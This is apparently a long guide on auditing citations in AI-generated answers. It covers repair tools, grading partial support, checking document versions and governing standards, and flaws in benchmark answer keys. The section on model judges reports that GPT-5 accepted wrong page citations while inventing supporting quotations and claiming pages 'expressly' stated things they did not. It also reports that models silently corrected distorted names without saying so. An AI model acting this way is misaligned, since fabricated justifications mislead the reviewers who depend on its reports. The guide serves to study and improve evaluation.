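*AtomCite* (2026), a system that checks and corrects page references in long documents, shows why a repair tool needs to be able to both move citations and remove claims. An earlier tool, CiteFix, was good at moving citations to the right page but couldn't remove invented claims. Another, RARR, which edits the text instead, rarely acted on wrong page references, and its edits damaged 6% of the correct claims. *AtomCite* can do both. In a test set built so that only 34.3% of the citations were right, it raised precision to 87–90% and kept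 about 92% of the correct claims.

The system did less well at moving citations in a set of naturally occurring errors. It acted on at least 97% of them, but when the fix was a new page number, it found the right page only 51–59% of the time. The right page was within two pages of the cited one in 69.3% of these cases. In the rest, the system removed the claim, although another page in the document supported it. Deleting a claim raises precision whether or not the claim was sound, so a team that reports an improvement should also report how many supported claims were deleted.

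People also misplace references. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, used software to check human solutions to logic problems, where each step of a solution lists the premises it relies on. Of the 230 steps they found that didn't follow from the listed premises, 191 did follow from the complete set. The share could be very different for web answers, because logic problems have few premises. Still, the result is another reason to check an answer's other sources when a claim's own citations don't support it.

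### How model judges go wrong

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a legal citation points to the wrong case or page. Lawyers often cite a particular page of a judgment. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and either substituted another case or changed only the page number. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page or document, then decided whether the citation supported the point.

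The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors when the cited case had been replaced with an unrelated one. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions, but it also rejected 13% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid citations, but it caught only 37% of the wrong page numbers.

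Some of the citations counted as missed errors may have been correct. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time, and a neighbouring page of the same judgment can support the same point by chance. Newer models may also do better. But Verma read the cases that GPT-5 had wrongly accepted and found a clear pattern in the mistakes.

In one of the errors that GPT-5 missed, the paragraph quotes a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The correct page is 364, but Verma had changed it to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that doesn't appear on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 claimed in its explanation that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that wasn't there. A human reviewer who read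 only the explanation would probably have been convinced.

GPT-5 also accepted wrong pages because they were on the right topic. These pages usually came from the same dispute and often discussed the same law. Systems that retrieve pages by topic can make the same mistake, so a judge like this will miss the errors those systems tend to produce.

The third fault was a failure to check quoted words. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. A text search would have flagged these without any judgement about meaning. It would also flag some genuine quotations where the writer has added brackets or left words out, so a person should check the ones it flags.

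Verma rewrote the instructions to address all three faults, telling the models to look for quoted words, to judge the specific page instead of the case as a whole, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. GPT-5 then caught 69% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56%, but it also rejected 17% of valid citations, up from 12%. The other models also rejected more wrong pages and more valid citations under the new instructions.

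It is probably safer to have the judge quote its evidence. Liu, Zhang and Liang had human annotators copy the sentences that supported each verdict. A model can do the same before it gives its verdict, and software can then check whether the copied sentences are on the saved page. This catches invented quotations, but the judge may still misread real ones.

Models can also correct an error without reporting it. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave eight models short passages with distorted citations, the models were very good at recognising passages unrelated to the claim but much worse at identifying a changed name. Their reasoning showed that they tended to restore the correct name before judging the sentence. An auditor can reduce this risk by using software to compare the names and numbers in the claim with those in the source.

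Different judges can give different rates of unsupported claims for the same citations. *OpenBioRQ* reports verdicts from two judges on 4,649 biomedical citations that led to real papers. GLM rated 15.9% of the papers as not supporting the claim, and Claude Opus rated 10.6% that way.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), a team of AI agents that writes and checks scientific papers, did better in a small test. Its citation checker found every citation that the researchers had pointed at the wrong paper, in all three runs, with no false alarms. A second checker found every claim that they had stretched beyond its evidence and wrongly flagged at most two others. These results are compatible with Verma's, because the planted citations led to a different paper, which models are good at detecting. A wrong passage from the right source is harder to detect, so a test of a judge should include such cases.

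### How often people misquote their sources

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical writing. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, which usually means the source didn't support the statement at all. One author wrote about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

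The total is lower than the 25.4% in their 2015 review because the new review counts repeated references to the same source differently. With the new method, the studies from the old review give 17.0%. Error rates have stayed about the same since the 1980s, but they vary widely between studies. Using their model, the researchers estimate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

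Many articles can misread the same source in the same way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe a survey of how many focus groups published studies had used, with a range of 1 to 96 per study. The survey team later checked 205 articles that referred to the survey and found that about half had mistaken a description of what researchers do for advice on what they should do.

*OpenBioRQ* offers the closest comparison with AI, since it also covers biomedical papers. It found that 10.6% or 15.9% of the models' citations didn't support the claim, depending on the judge, compared with 8.0% for major errors by human authors. Another 46.7% gave only partial support, compared with 7.8% for minor human errors. The judges read only titles and abstracts, which would inflate both of the models' rates, so the real gap in citations that don't support the claim may be small.

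## Grading partial support

Some studies count partially supported claims as successes, some as failures, and some as half a success. This choice can change a support rate by more than 40 percentage points, so an auditor should set the rule before grading starts.

### How a source can support less than the claim says

In the table below, the examples about seizures, plague, side effects and Ebola come from *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The others are fictional.

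| Problem | Cited source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Staff can claim taxi fares | Staff can claim taxi fares and mileage |
| Dropped condition | The shop gives refunds to customers with a receipt | The shop gives refunds |
| Wider population | A trial in children with one type of prolonged seizure | A statement about patients with prolonged seizures in general |
| "May" becomes "does" | Men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague | Men were more susceptible |
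| Association becomes cause | A drug is associated with a side effect, but the study could not establish the cause | The drug causes the side effect |
| Range becomes one figure | One Ebola patient typically infects about 1.5 to 2 others | One Ebola patient infects 2 others |
| Old figure becomes current | The club had 400 members in March 2023 | The club has 400 members |
| Combined sources | One page: a drug lowers blood pressure. Another page: high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke | The drug prevents strokes |

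An auditor can split the claim about taxi fares and mileage into a supported claim and an unsupported one. The claim about plague can't be split this way because its only fault is that it's too strong, which putting "may" back would fix.

When a claim gets a number wrong, the source sometimes contradicts it rather than partially supporting it. If the claim were that one Ebola patient infects five others, the source would contradict it.

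Combining sources doesn't always work as well as it did in the expenses example. The two pages about the drug support each step of the argument but not its conclusion, because a drug can lower blood pressure and still fail to prevent strokes.

Model judges often miss overstatement. Wang and colleagues assembled 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within what the passage supports and the other slightly overstates it. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each claim separately. With ordinary instructions to grade support, they failed to give the careful claim the higher grade in 47.2% of cases, counting ties and unusable replies as failures.

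The failure rate fell to 24.5% when the researchers told the judge to check whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. Adding a list of the kinds of overstatement to look for did not change the rate, so a judge may not need a long checklist. A simple program that looked for changes such as "may" to "will" failed on 23.2% of the pairs. The researchers designed it around the overstatements in their test, so it could do worse on ordinary answers, but it takes almost no computing power to run alongside a model.

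The researchers chose passages that were easy to overstate, so their figures show a weakness in the judges but don't measure how often AI answers overstate their sources.

### Where the scales draw the line

Studies grade support on scales of two to five levels. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a four-class system that checks academic citations against the full text of the cited paper. *InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests software that writes literature surveys, and its "supported" rate includes partial support.

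| Levels | Where researchers used it | How it treats partial support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Human annotators in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* | Counts it as no support |
| 2 | Published rate in Lin and colleagues | Counts it as support |
| 3 | Model judge in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* | Full support needs "most information in the statement"; partial support needs "more than half of the content" |
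| 4 | Haan | Full support needs "complete factual alignment"; with partial support, the claim lacks important context or qualifications |
| 5 | *Verified Misguidance* | Scores run from 1 to 5, and 2 or below is a failure |

A grading scale with more levels doesn't always distinguish finer degrees of support. Haan's fourth class is for uncertain cases, while Zhang and colleagues use their fourth to separate sources that contradict a claim from sources that don't address it.

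The three-level instructions, which come from the earlier benchmark LongBench-Cite, are hard to apply. "Most" and "more than half" mean nearly the same thing. The instructions then limit full support to statements "almost identical" to part of the source, which would exclude many accurate paraphrases. Their example of partial support is a statement with one of two points supported, which is exactly half. Depending on which sentence the judge follows, a statement with three correct facts and one invented fact could get full marks.

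Haan's line for full support is much clearer, but the other classes overlap. Three of the examples overstate a cautious source, and each ends up in a different class:

- The claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% cut in the risk of cardiovascular disease is partially supported. The source gives up to 50% in some studies and notes that results vary.
- The claim that coffee cures cancer is unsupported. The source mentions compounds that may lower the risk of certain cancers.
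- The claim that vitamin D supplements prevent all cases of osteoporosis is uncertain. The source describes varying effectiveness.

A useful test for partial support is whether a qualification would repair the claim. The exercise and vitamin D claims have partial support, because exercise can cut the risk by up to 50% in some studies and vitamin D may prevent some cases of osteoporosis. The coffee claim has none, because its source is about prevention and no qualification would make that source support a claim about a cure. Strictly speaking, the sources also contradict the exercise and vitamin D claims, since results that vary are not guaranteed. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, one contradicted point decides the verdict, so a judge that follows it might fail both claims. An auditor can use either rule but should publish which one it uses.

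People and models disagree about where full support ends, and either can be the stricter grader. Two annotators each graded 70 of Zhang and colleagues' pairs of claims and quotations. One disagreed with the model judge on six pairs and the other on eight, and both gave the higher grade every time. Nine of these 14 disagreements were between full and partial support. The judge's instructions to choose the lower grade when in doubt probably contributed to the differences.

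Other model judges were more lenient than people. In Lin and colleagues' check of 24 citations, the model was more lenient in all four disagreements. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of 15 researchers. The researchers agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and in 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%, so clearer claims also make grading more consistent.

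A separate label for overstatement can make a model stricter. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), out of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model's strict use of the label "overstated".

### What the line does to the result

*OpenBioRQ* shows that the share of citations counted as supported depends heavily on how partial support is treated. The main judge, GLM-5.1, rated 37.4% of the 4,649 citations as fully supported, 46.7% as partially supported and 15.9% as unsupported. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 28.1% as partially supported and 10.6% as unsupported, which leaves roughly 60% fully supported.

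| Rule | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Only full support counts | 37% | About 60% |
| Partial support gets half a mark | 61% | About 75% |
| Partial support counts in full | 84% | 89% |

The strict rate, which counts only full support, is closer to what a reader expects from a citation, but here it differs by more than 20 points between judges. The rate that counts any support differs by about five.

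Giving half marks for partial support can produce the same score for two different kinds of system. GLM-5.1's verdicts give 61%, but so would a system with full support for 61% of its claims and none for the rest. The first system mostly needs more careful wording, while the second needs better sources or fewer claims.

Counting partial support narrowed the gap between DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 but did not change their order. GLM-5.1 judged 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations and 30% of Qwen3.6's to be fully supported. Including partial support raised these rates to 87% and 80%.

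Some citations graded as partial support offered very little. A stricter check of 25 of them counted a paper as no support if it was only loosely related, covered the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction, and ten failed. Because the sample was so small, the true share of partial citations that would fail could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Even 23% would add about six percentage points to Claude's 10.6% rate of unsupported citations.

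### Why another study found few partial cases

By contrast, *Verified Misguidance* found few citations with partial support among 761,495. Most had either full support or no basis in the source.

The subject matter probably isn't the main reason. *OpenBioRQ* covers unsolved biomedical questions, which may lead models to go beyond the evidence, while *Verified Misguidance* used questions from 28 online communities on subjects from medicine to aviation. But in the second study, the failure rate depended more on the model than on the type of question.

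The number of levels can't explain the difference either, because a five-level scale has more intermediate grades than a three-level one. Unit size can't explain it, because *Verified Misguidance* graded up to two sentences at a time, and longer units should produce more partial support.

The choice of judge model is a more likely cause. Replacing GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.7 cut the partial share in *OpenBioRQ* from 46.7% to 28.1%, although both judges used only titles and abstracts. *Verified Misguidance* used a third model, gpt-4o-mini, but that model's verdicts agreed well with human verdicts on 200 test cases, so it is unlikely to have missed most of the partial support.

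The judges also read different amounts of text. *Verified Misguidance* compared claims with the text of the cited page. A judge that reads only an abstract could miss details that would turn partial support into full support. When the *OpenBioRQ* judge read the full text of 149 papers instead, it still found 16.1% unsupported. Using abstracts therefore doesn't seem to inflate the unsupported share, but it could still inflate the partially supported share.

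The choice of judge and the use of abstracts probably explain much of the difference, and the wording of the five levels may explain some of it. Separating these causes would require grading the same citations with both judges, both scales and both amounts of text.

### The length of the cited passage

Some systems cite a whole page and others cite a single sentence. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* tested how this difference affects the scores. The researchers divided documents into passages of one to 32 sentences, asked four models to cite them by number, and then compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

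In one example, the model gives a correct answer and cites a sentence that names Alberic III, but the relationship stated in the answer is clear only from the two neighbouring sentences. The citation doesn't fully support the answer. A citation to a passage containing all three sentences would fully support it.

The researchers compared the four models at four amounts of cited text. The combined score for precision and recall was highest with passages of four to eight sentences in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and with longer passages in the other four. Moving from single sentences to the best passage length changed answer accuracy by only −2.3% to +4.4% across the four models. A system's citation score can therefore improve a lot while its answers stay about as accurate.

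Part of the improvement comes from how the study measures precision. A passage counts as relevant if it contains some of the statement's key information, so a long passage can include many irrelevant sentences without penalty. GPT-120B's precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence passages to 0.85 with 16-sentence passages. Recall is a fairer test because the judge reads all the cited text together. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, recall was highest with passages shorter than the longest ones tested.

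Long passages may also be harder to grade. The judge's recall verdicts matched human ones 85.7% of the time for passages of one or two sentences and 78.8% of the time for passages of 16 or 32. The check covered only 200 statements, so the difference could be due to chance. The annotators said they often had to read beyond the shortest passages to judge a claim, and that with the longest ones, most of the work was finding the relevant part.

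An auditor should grade the text that the citation gives to the reader. If a link leads to a web page, that means the whole page. If the system highlights one sentence, the auditor should grade that sentence first, then read the text around it and record whether the verdict changes. A comparison between systems that cite sentences and systems that cite pages should include a second set of grades, with both kinds of system graded on the same amount of text.

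### Labelling the relation instead

A grade shows how much of a claim the source supports, but not how the model got from the source to the claim. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes labelling the relation between the two, with candidate labels for direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction (a general conclusion from particular evidence) and support that depends on an extra assumption.

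They illustrate the idea with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". If someone asks what the cat sat on, "a mat" is a quotation. If someone asks whether the cat is able to sit, "yes" is a deduction. If someone asks whether an animal sat on the mat, "yes" depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal. An ordinary scale would mark all three answers as supported.

The researchers also gave four commercial systems a fictional company report listing total revenue of $847.2 million and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with the surrounding words and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth called it just "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. An answer to a question such as "Is Acme doing well?" is further from the text, because it depends on how the model interprets "doing well".

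These labels could help readers decide which claims to check closely. A quotation takes seconds to confirm, while a judgement about a company's health may rest on criteria the reader doesn't share. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a plain "supported" label discourages readers from asking how the source supports the claim.

The proposal does not yet have a final list of labels and has not been tested with readers. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference rests on an unstated assumption, so annotators may struggle to apply that label consistently. They also leave open how to label a claim that draws on several passages, especially if the passages disagree.

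Labeling each claim as a quotation, paraphrase or inference would work better alongside grades of support than in place of them. A paraphrase can drop a condition, and a general conclusion inferred from a source can be reasonable or far too broad, so the label alone doesn't show whether a claim goes beyond its source. An auditor could already record these labels and give the inferences a second reading.

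### A scoring rule

The following rule works for most audits:

1. Split each sentence into atomic claims, but keep every condition, population, date and "may" with the claim it limits.
2. Read the cited text and write down the strongest version of the claim that it supports.
3. Mark the claim as supported if that version is at least as strong as the claim. Mark it as partially supported if a qualification would repair it, and as unsupported otherwise.
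4. For each partially supported claim, record the problem and whether it could change what the reader does. For each unsupported claim, record whether the source contradicts it or doesn't address it.
5. Publish the number of claims in every class, along with the rule for partial support.

The second step makes the judge compare the strength of the claim with that of the evidence, and it produces a correction that the system's developers can use. Wang and colleagues recorded a similar correction for every pair in their test.

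Splitting sentences into separate claims before grading them removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each with a citation. The cited pages fully support four, partially support five and don't support one. Three of the partially supported sentences each state two facts, only one of which is in the source. The other two each overstate a single fact. The other five sentences in the answer each state one fact. Splitting them all gives 13 claims.

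| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) | 1 (10%) |
| 13 claims | 7 (54%) | 2 (15%) | 4 (31%) |

Before the split, the support rate is 40% if partial support doesn't count and 90% if it does. Afterwards, the two rates are 54% and 69%. The auditor can report 54% as the main rate and list the two overstated claims beside it. The auditor can also now see three unsupported facts in sentences that had been graded as partially supported.

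## Checking that the cited version is the one in force

A superseded document can pass the support test because its content matches the answer, as with the 2024 policy in the parental leave example. Companies often leave old documents online without marking them as replaced, so the page may not show that it is out of date.

### Why search finds the old version

The document that answers a question may use different words from the question. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The closest match is the original report of the flaw, which names both the library and the flaw but lists no fix. The note announcing the fix came out two months later and reads like any other release announcement. A search by similarity of meaning ranked that note 420th among 2,300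 documents, so a system that uses only the top few results would answer from the old report.

Bacellar then tested real pairs of documents from three fields. The table shows how often the later document in each pair appeared in the top five results.

| Documents | Pairs | Keyword search | Similarity search | Search plus lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and the releases that fixed them | 159 | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
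| US Supreme Court cases and the rulings that overruled them | 122 | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| Drug labels and recall notices | 500 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

Keyword search did well on court cases because a ruling usually names the case it overrules. The method in the last column first searches for the old document, which is easy to find, and then looks up the later one in a stored list of links between documents. The lists were complete because Bacellar had built the tests from known pairs. The high scores therefore show how useful a complete list is, but a company would still have to compile one. The drug test is a weaker example than the other two, because recalling a contaminated batch doesn't normally end a drug's approval.

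Larger search models did not solve the problem. On the security questions, none of the seven models that Bacellar compared found the release note more than 28.3% of the time. These failures also led to wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini wrongly described the flaw as unpatched for 39% of the questions when it was given similarity search results, compared with 16% when it was given results from the lookup method.

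Similarity search can also fail when the versions are almost identical. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. Version 2.0 doesn't have that setting, which PyTorch added in 2.1. The pages for later versions all discuss the setting, and the version number in the question had little effect on the ranking, so the search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven.

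Favouring recent documents can keep out many outdated articles, but it can also exclude current ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, such as a basketball player's move from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets. They put the old and new articles into one collection and searched it by keyword. The top five results included a current article for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. When they ranked older articles lower, the share of questions with an outdated article in the top five fell to 49.5%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70.2%.

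Finding the current page doesn't guarantee a current answer either. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B one passage with the right answer and another that was only on the same topic, it answered correctly 93.2% of the time. Adding one outdated passage cut this to 81.1% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4.1% to 14.1%, even though the model had the date of every passage and an instruction to prefer the latest. Newer models may do better, but an auditor still can't assume that a system that retrieves the current version will cite it.

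### Recording dates and scope

The version in force may be older than the newest one. An employer may publish a policy months before it takes effect, or issue a new one that applies to only one office. Software makers often maintain several versions at once. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5, for example, came out on the same day.

Bacellar tests this problem using employees who need permission to trade shares. A company approves a trade and later bans trading in that share, which overrides the approval. When the collection also held unrelated decisions about the same employee and share, picking later documents by date succeeded on 65.2% of the hardest questions. Adding rules about which kinds of decision override others raised this to 77.6%.

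The auditor therefore needs a register that records, for each document, when it took effect, when it ended, what replaced it, and where and to whom it applies. The auditor then determines which date the question concerns. Suppose that an employee in London asks in June 2026 about leave for a baby due that August, and that every policy in the register takes effect on 1 January and ends on 31 December.

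| Cited document | In force | Replaced by | Applies to | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 leave policy | 2024–2025 | 2026 policy | UK staff | Superseded |
| 2026 leave policy | 2026 | 2027 policy | UK staff | In force |
| 2027 leave policy | From 2027 | None yet | UK staff | Not yet in force |
| Dublin leave policy | From 2025 | None yet | Irish staff | Wrong scope |

It's best to check scope first, because the Dublin policy would be wrong for this employee on any date. A document that covers the employee is in force if the date in question falls between its start and end dates, inclusive. If the auditor can't establish the dates or scope, the citation belongs in a separate "version unknown" class, like the citations to pages that would not open.

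A replacement may itself have been replaced, so the auditor has to follow the links to the end. Bacellar defines the "authority closure" of a document as the document plus everything that supersedes it, directly or through a chain, and the "active frontier" as the documents in the closure that no other document in it supersedes. If the 2024 policy had replaced one from 2022, the closure of the 2022 policy in June 2026 would contain all three policies that had taken effect by then, and the frontier would contain only the 2026 policy. The frontier can contain several documents, for instance when one replaces the rules on pay and another the rules on notice. Checking whether documents in force disagree with each other is a separate step.

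For a company's own documents, the department that issued them should be able to supply the dates. For British Acts of Parliament, the government's legislation website publishes dated versions. If some versions are missing, the auditor may have to settle for a range of dates. Stuhlmann and colleagues removed intermediate versions of software documentation and asked their system when features had changed. It named the right version for 82.2% of the questions when all the versions were available, but for only 19.6% when 26% of them were left. Even then, it found the two surviving versions on either side of the change for 85.0% of the questions.

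### Questions about an old version

Sometimes the old version is the right one to cite. An employee who asks in June 2026 about leave taken in 2025 needs the 2024 policy, and the auditor would count the 2026 policy as not yet in force at the time of the leave. If a question neither states nor implies a date, the auditor can use the date of the answer. A new policy may also let people already on leave finish it on the old terms, so the register should include these exceptions.

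When an answer compares versions, each citation should match the version its claim describes. If an answer states that leave was 12 weeks under the 2024 policy and is now 16 under the 2026 policy, both citations can be correct. An auditor who labelled the first citation superseded would penalise an accurate claim about the earlier policy.

Stuhlmann and colleagues built two sets of questions to test whether systems can find a particular version of a document. One has 869 questions on 882 versions of software documents. The other has 547 questions on 355 versions of parts of five UK Acts, including the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018, with each version dated by when it came into force. Some questions ask what a named version contained, while others ask which versions exist, what changed between two of them or when a change first appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions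 from the documents, and GPT-5.4 marked the answers.

Their system, VersionRAG, labels every passage with its document and version and stores the versions in order. It also compares neighbouring versions and saves a description of each change. A language model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and the system searches only that version. For questions about changes, it searches the saved descriptions instead. The researchers tested it with four language models.

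| Question set | Ordinary retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 34–58% correct | 84–94% correct |
| UK law | 21–26% correct | 68–75% correct |

Most of the improvement came from restricting the search to the right version. GPT-5.4-mini answered 40.5% of the software questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, 85.5% with a simple version filter and 94.4% with the full system. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by labelling its documents by version and filtering on those labels.

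The saved descriptions helped most with questions about when something changed. The documentation for Python 3.13 includes a setting called PYTHON_PRESITE that the documentation for 3.12 lacks, but neither page gives the version that added it. Descriptions of such changes raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions from 59% to 86%. A link to the 3.13 page shows only that the setting existed by then, so an answer claiming that it was new in 3.13 must also cite the 3.12 page.

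These scores measure whether the answers are correct, but not whether the citations are. The questions about a particular version also name it, whereas an employee who asks about parental leave is unlikely to mention the 2026 policy. The system would first have to work out which policy applies to that employee, which this test doesn't measure.

### Repealed laws, overruled cases and retracted papers

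The same checks work for laws, court cases and research papers. In all three, the old text usually remains available and still supports the claim, but the document that repealed, overruled or retracted it may be somewhere else.

If a law ends without a replacement, the register should give the end date and "none" under replacements. A citation to the law for any later date still counts as superseded. Amendments need the same care, because individual sections can change while an Act remains in force for decades, so a citation to the right Act can lead to the wrong version of a section.

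For court cases, the auditor has to find any later ruling that overruled the one cited. Searching for the case's name is a good start, but searching with a question in everyday legal language may not find the later ruling. Bacellar examined 82 extracts from rulings that overruled earlier cases. Words such as "overrule" or "abrogate" appeared in 88% of them, but "good law" and "controlling precedent", which a lawyer might use in the question, appeared in none. The register should also record which point the later court rejected, because the rest of the earlier ruling may still stand.

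A repealed law remains the right source for questions about the period when it applied, but a retraction for faulty data means that the paper's finding was unreliable from the start. If the paper was retracted after the system gave its answer, the auditor should note this, since the answer couldn't have reflected the retraction. A retracted paper can still be cited for claims about the retraction itself or about what the paper originally reported.

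### Finding the standard that governs the question

A system can cite a current document accurately and still miss the one that governs the question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 750 cases based on real, anonymised hospital records. In one type of case, the system had to use an international kidney guideline to decide whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. All the cases shared one collection of guidelines and policies, so the system had to find the relevant ones itself. It then had to cite the document and line numbers behind each claim about policy.

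For each type of case, the researchers had a list, drawn up with clinicians, of one to four governing documents. They compared the citations with this list and used a language model to judge whether each cited passage supported its claim.

| Score | What it measures | Range across 16 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Citations whose document and lines exist | 95–100% |
| Support | Existing cited passages that support their claim | 47–81% |
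| Document precision | Cited documents that govern the case | 76–90% |
| Document recall | Governing documents that the report cites | 41–70% |

If three documents govern a case and a report cites one of them plus one that does not govern it, the report's document precision is 50% and its document recall is 33%.

The systems that supported their claims best did not find the most governing documents. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest support score, with 81% of its cited passages supporting their claims, but it cited only 52% of the governing documents. Claude Opus 5 cited the most governing documents, 70%, but its support score was only 56%. The true support scores may be somewhat higher, because the judges sometimes gave too little credit to claims that closely followed the source's wording.

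A correct verdict is weak evidence that a system consulted the right standard. When the researchers removed the policy documents and reran 148 cases with five systems, accuracy did not reliably change. The systems may have learned many of the standards during training.

The benchmark checks whether a system cited the governing document, but not whether it cited the current edition. A company could adapt the method by including both old and new editions in the collection and listing only the applicable one as governing. For a review of past treatment, that would be the edition in force when the patient received care. The researchers had a related difficulty when testing their rules for scoring the systems' investigations. One of the rules that the model judges disagreed about most concerned a heart-failure treatment whose correct standard depends on the era.

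### When the answer key is wrong

A version audit uses the register and any list of governing documents as its answer key. If the key has a wrong date, the auditor will reject correct citations and accept incorrect ones. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine public tests in which a system applies written rules to a case, and found several kinds of error in the answer keys and scoring programs.

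In one of the tests, a step on a tax form is to subtract one figure from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key never replaced negative results with zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, so the key showed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703 under the form's rules. A model that followed the form would have been marked wrong. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers.

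Another test had a correct answer key, but its scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the answer, turning $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. Rescoring the same answers with a corrected program raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The test also sometimes supplied only an extract from the tax law. In one case, the full law supported the expected answer, but the extract lacked the tax rates needed to reach it.

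These errors did not involve outdated policies, but a register can contain similar mistakes. Someone may enter a policy's publication date instead of the date it took effect, or save the policy without the appendix that amends it. Stuhlmann and colleagues had two people check 120 of the answers in their own key. Two were wrong, both because versions were in the wrong order. In one, the key placed a trial release after the finished release with the same number.

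An auditor can catch some of these mistakes by having a second person check a sample of the register against the documents. The sample should include citations labelled in force as well as those labelled superseded, since checking only the latter would miss citations wrongly labelled in force. Each correction should cite the passage that justifies it. Xiao and Cai followed a similar rule, and in one case they rejected a possible correction after a closer reading.

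### Combining version and support

In this invented audit of 100 citations, the cited document supports the claim in 90 cases. Partial support counts as no support.

| Version | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Superseded | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Not yet in force | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Of the citations, 90% support their claim and 76% lead to the version in force, but only 72% do both. The auditor has to check both properties for each citation, because multiplying the two overall rates can give the wrong figure. Here it would give 68%, which is too low because the old documents were also more likely to lack support.

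For each of the 18 citations that pass the support test but fail the version test, the auditor should compare the claim with the document that applies. Suppose 13 of the claims are also supported by that document. The company can keep those and change the links. The other five are wrong for the person who asked, and the company should correct them first, because an employee who clicks the link will find a page that appears to confirm the mistake.

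## Judging whether the source is good enough

A page can support a claim and be current, yet come from someone in no position to know whether the claim is true. How much this matters depends on the claim, as these invented examples show.

| Source | Good enough for | Not good enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Personal cooking blog | How long the author bakes a lasagne | How much paracetamol a child can take |
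| Manufacturer's product page | The weight of the company's bicycle | Whether the bicycle is safer than its rivals |
| News report | What a minister announced yesterday | How well a vaccine works |
| Patient forum | What patients find hardest about a treatment | How often the treatment succeeds |

An auditor should ask how the publisher would know the particular fact being cited and what would happen if it were wrong. A food blogger knows how long they bake their own lasagne, and a mistake would ruin the reader's dinner. But the same blog isn't a good enough source for a drug dose, because the blogger has no special knowledge of doses and a mistake could kill someone.

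Large audits can't check whether each claim's source is good enough, so they use shortcuts. Some look up a credibility score for the whole site, some run a checklist on the page, and some look up the field and type of source in a table.

### Scores for whole sites

Xu and colleagues used PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. PC1 covers 11,520 sites, and software can look up a site's score without reading the page.

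Nearly every page on a site gets the same score, so a poor page on a good site gets full credit. A newspaper's sponsored article counts as much as its investigations. The US National Institutes of Health hosts large archives of outside researchers' papers under its nih.gov address, so a weak study of 12 patients would be scored on the institutes' reputation.

Many sites also have no PC1 score, and PC1 covered only 60.4% of the links in Google's AI Overviews. It has no entry for nfl.com, although that is probably the best source for the date of the NFL draft. Each site also has one score for all purposes, so its score is the same whether it is cited for a football result or a drug dose.

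### Checklists for pages

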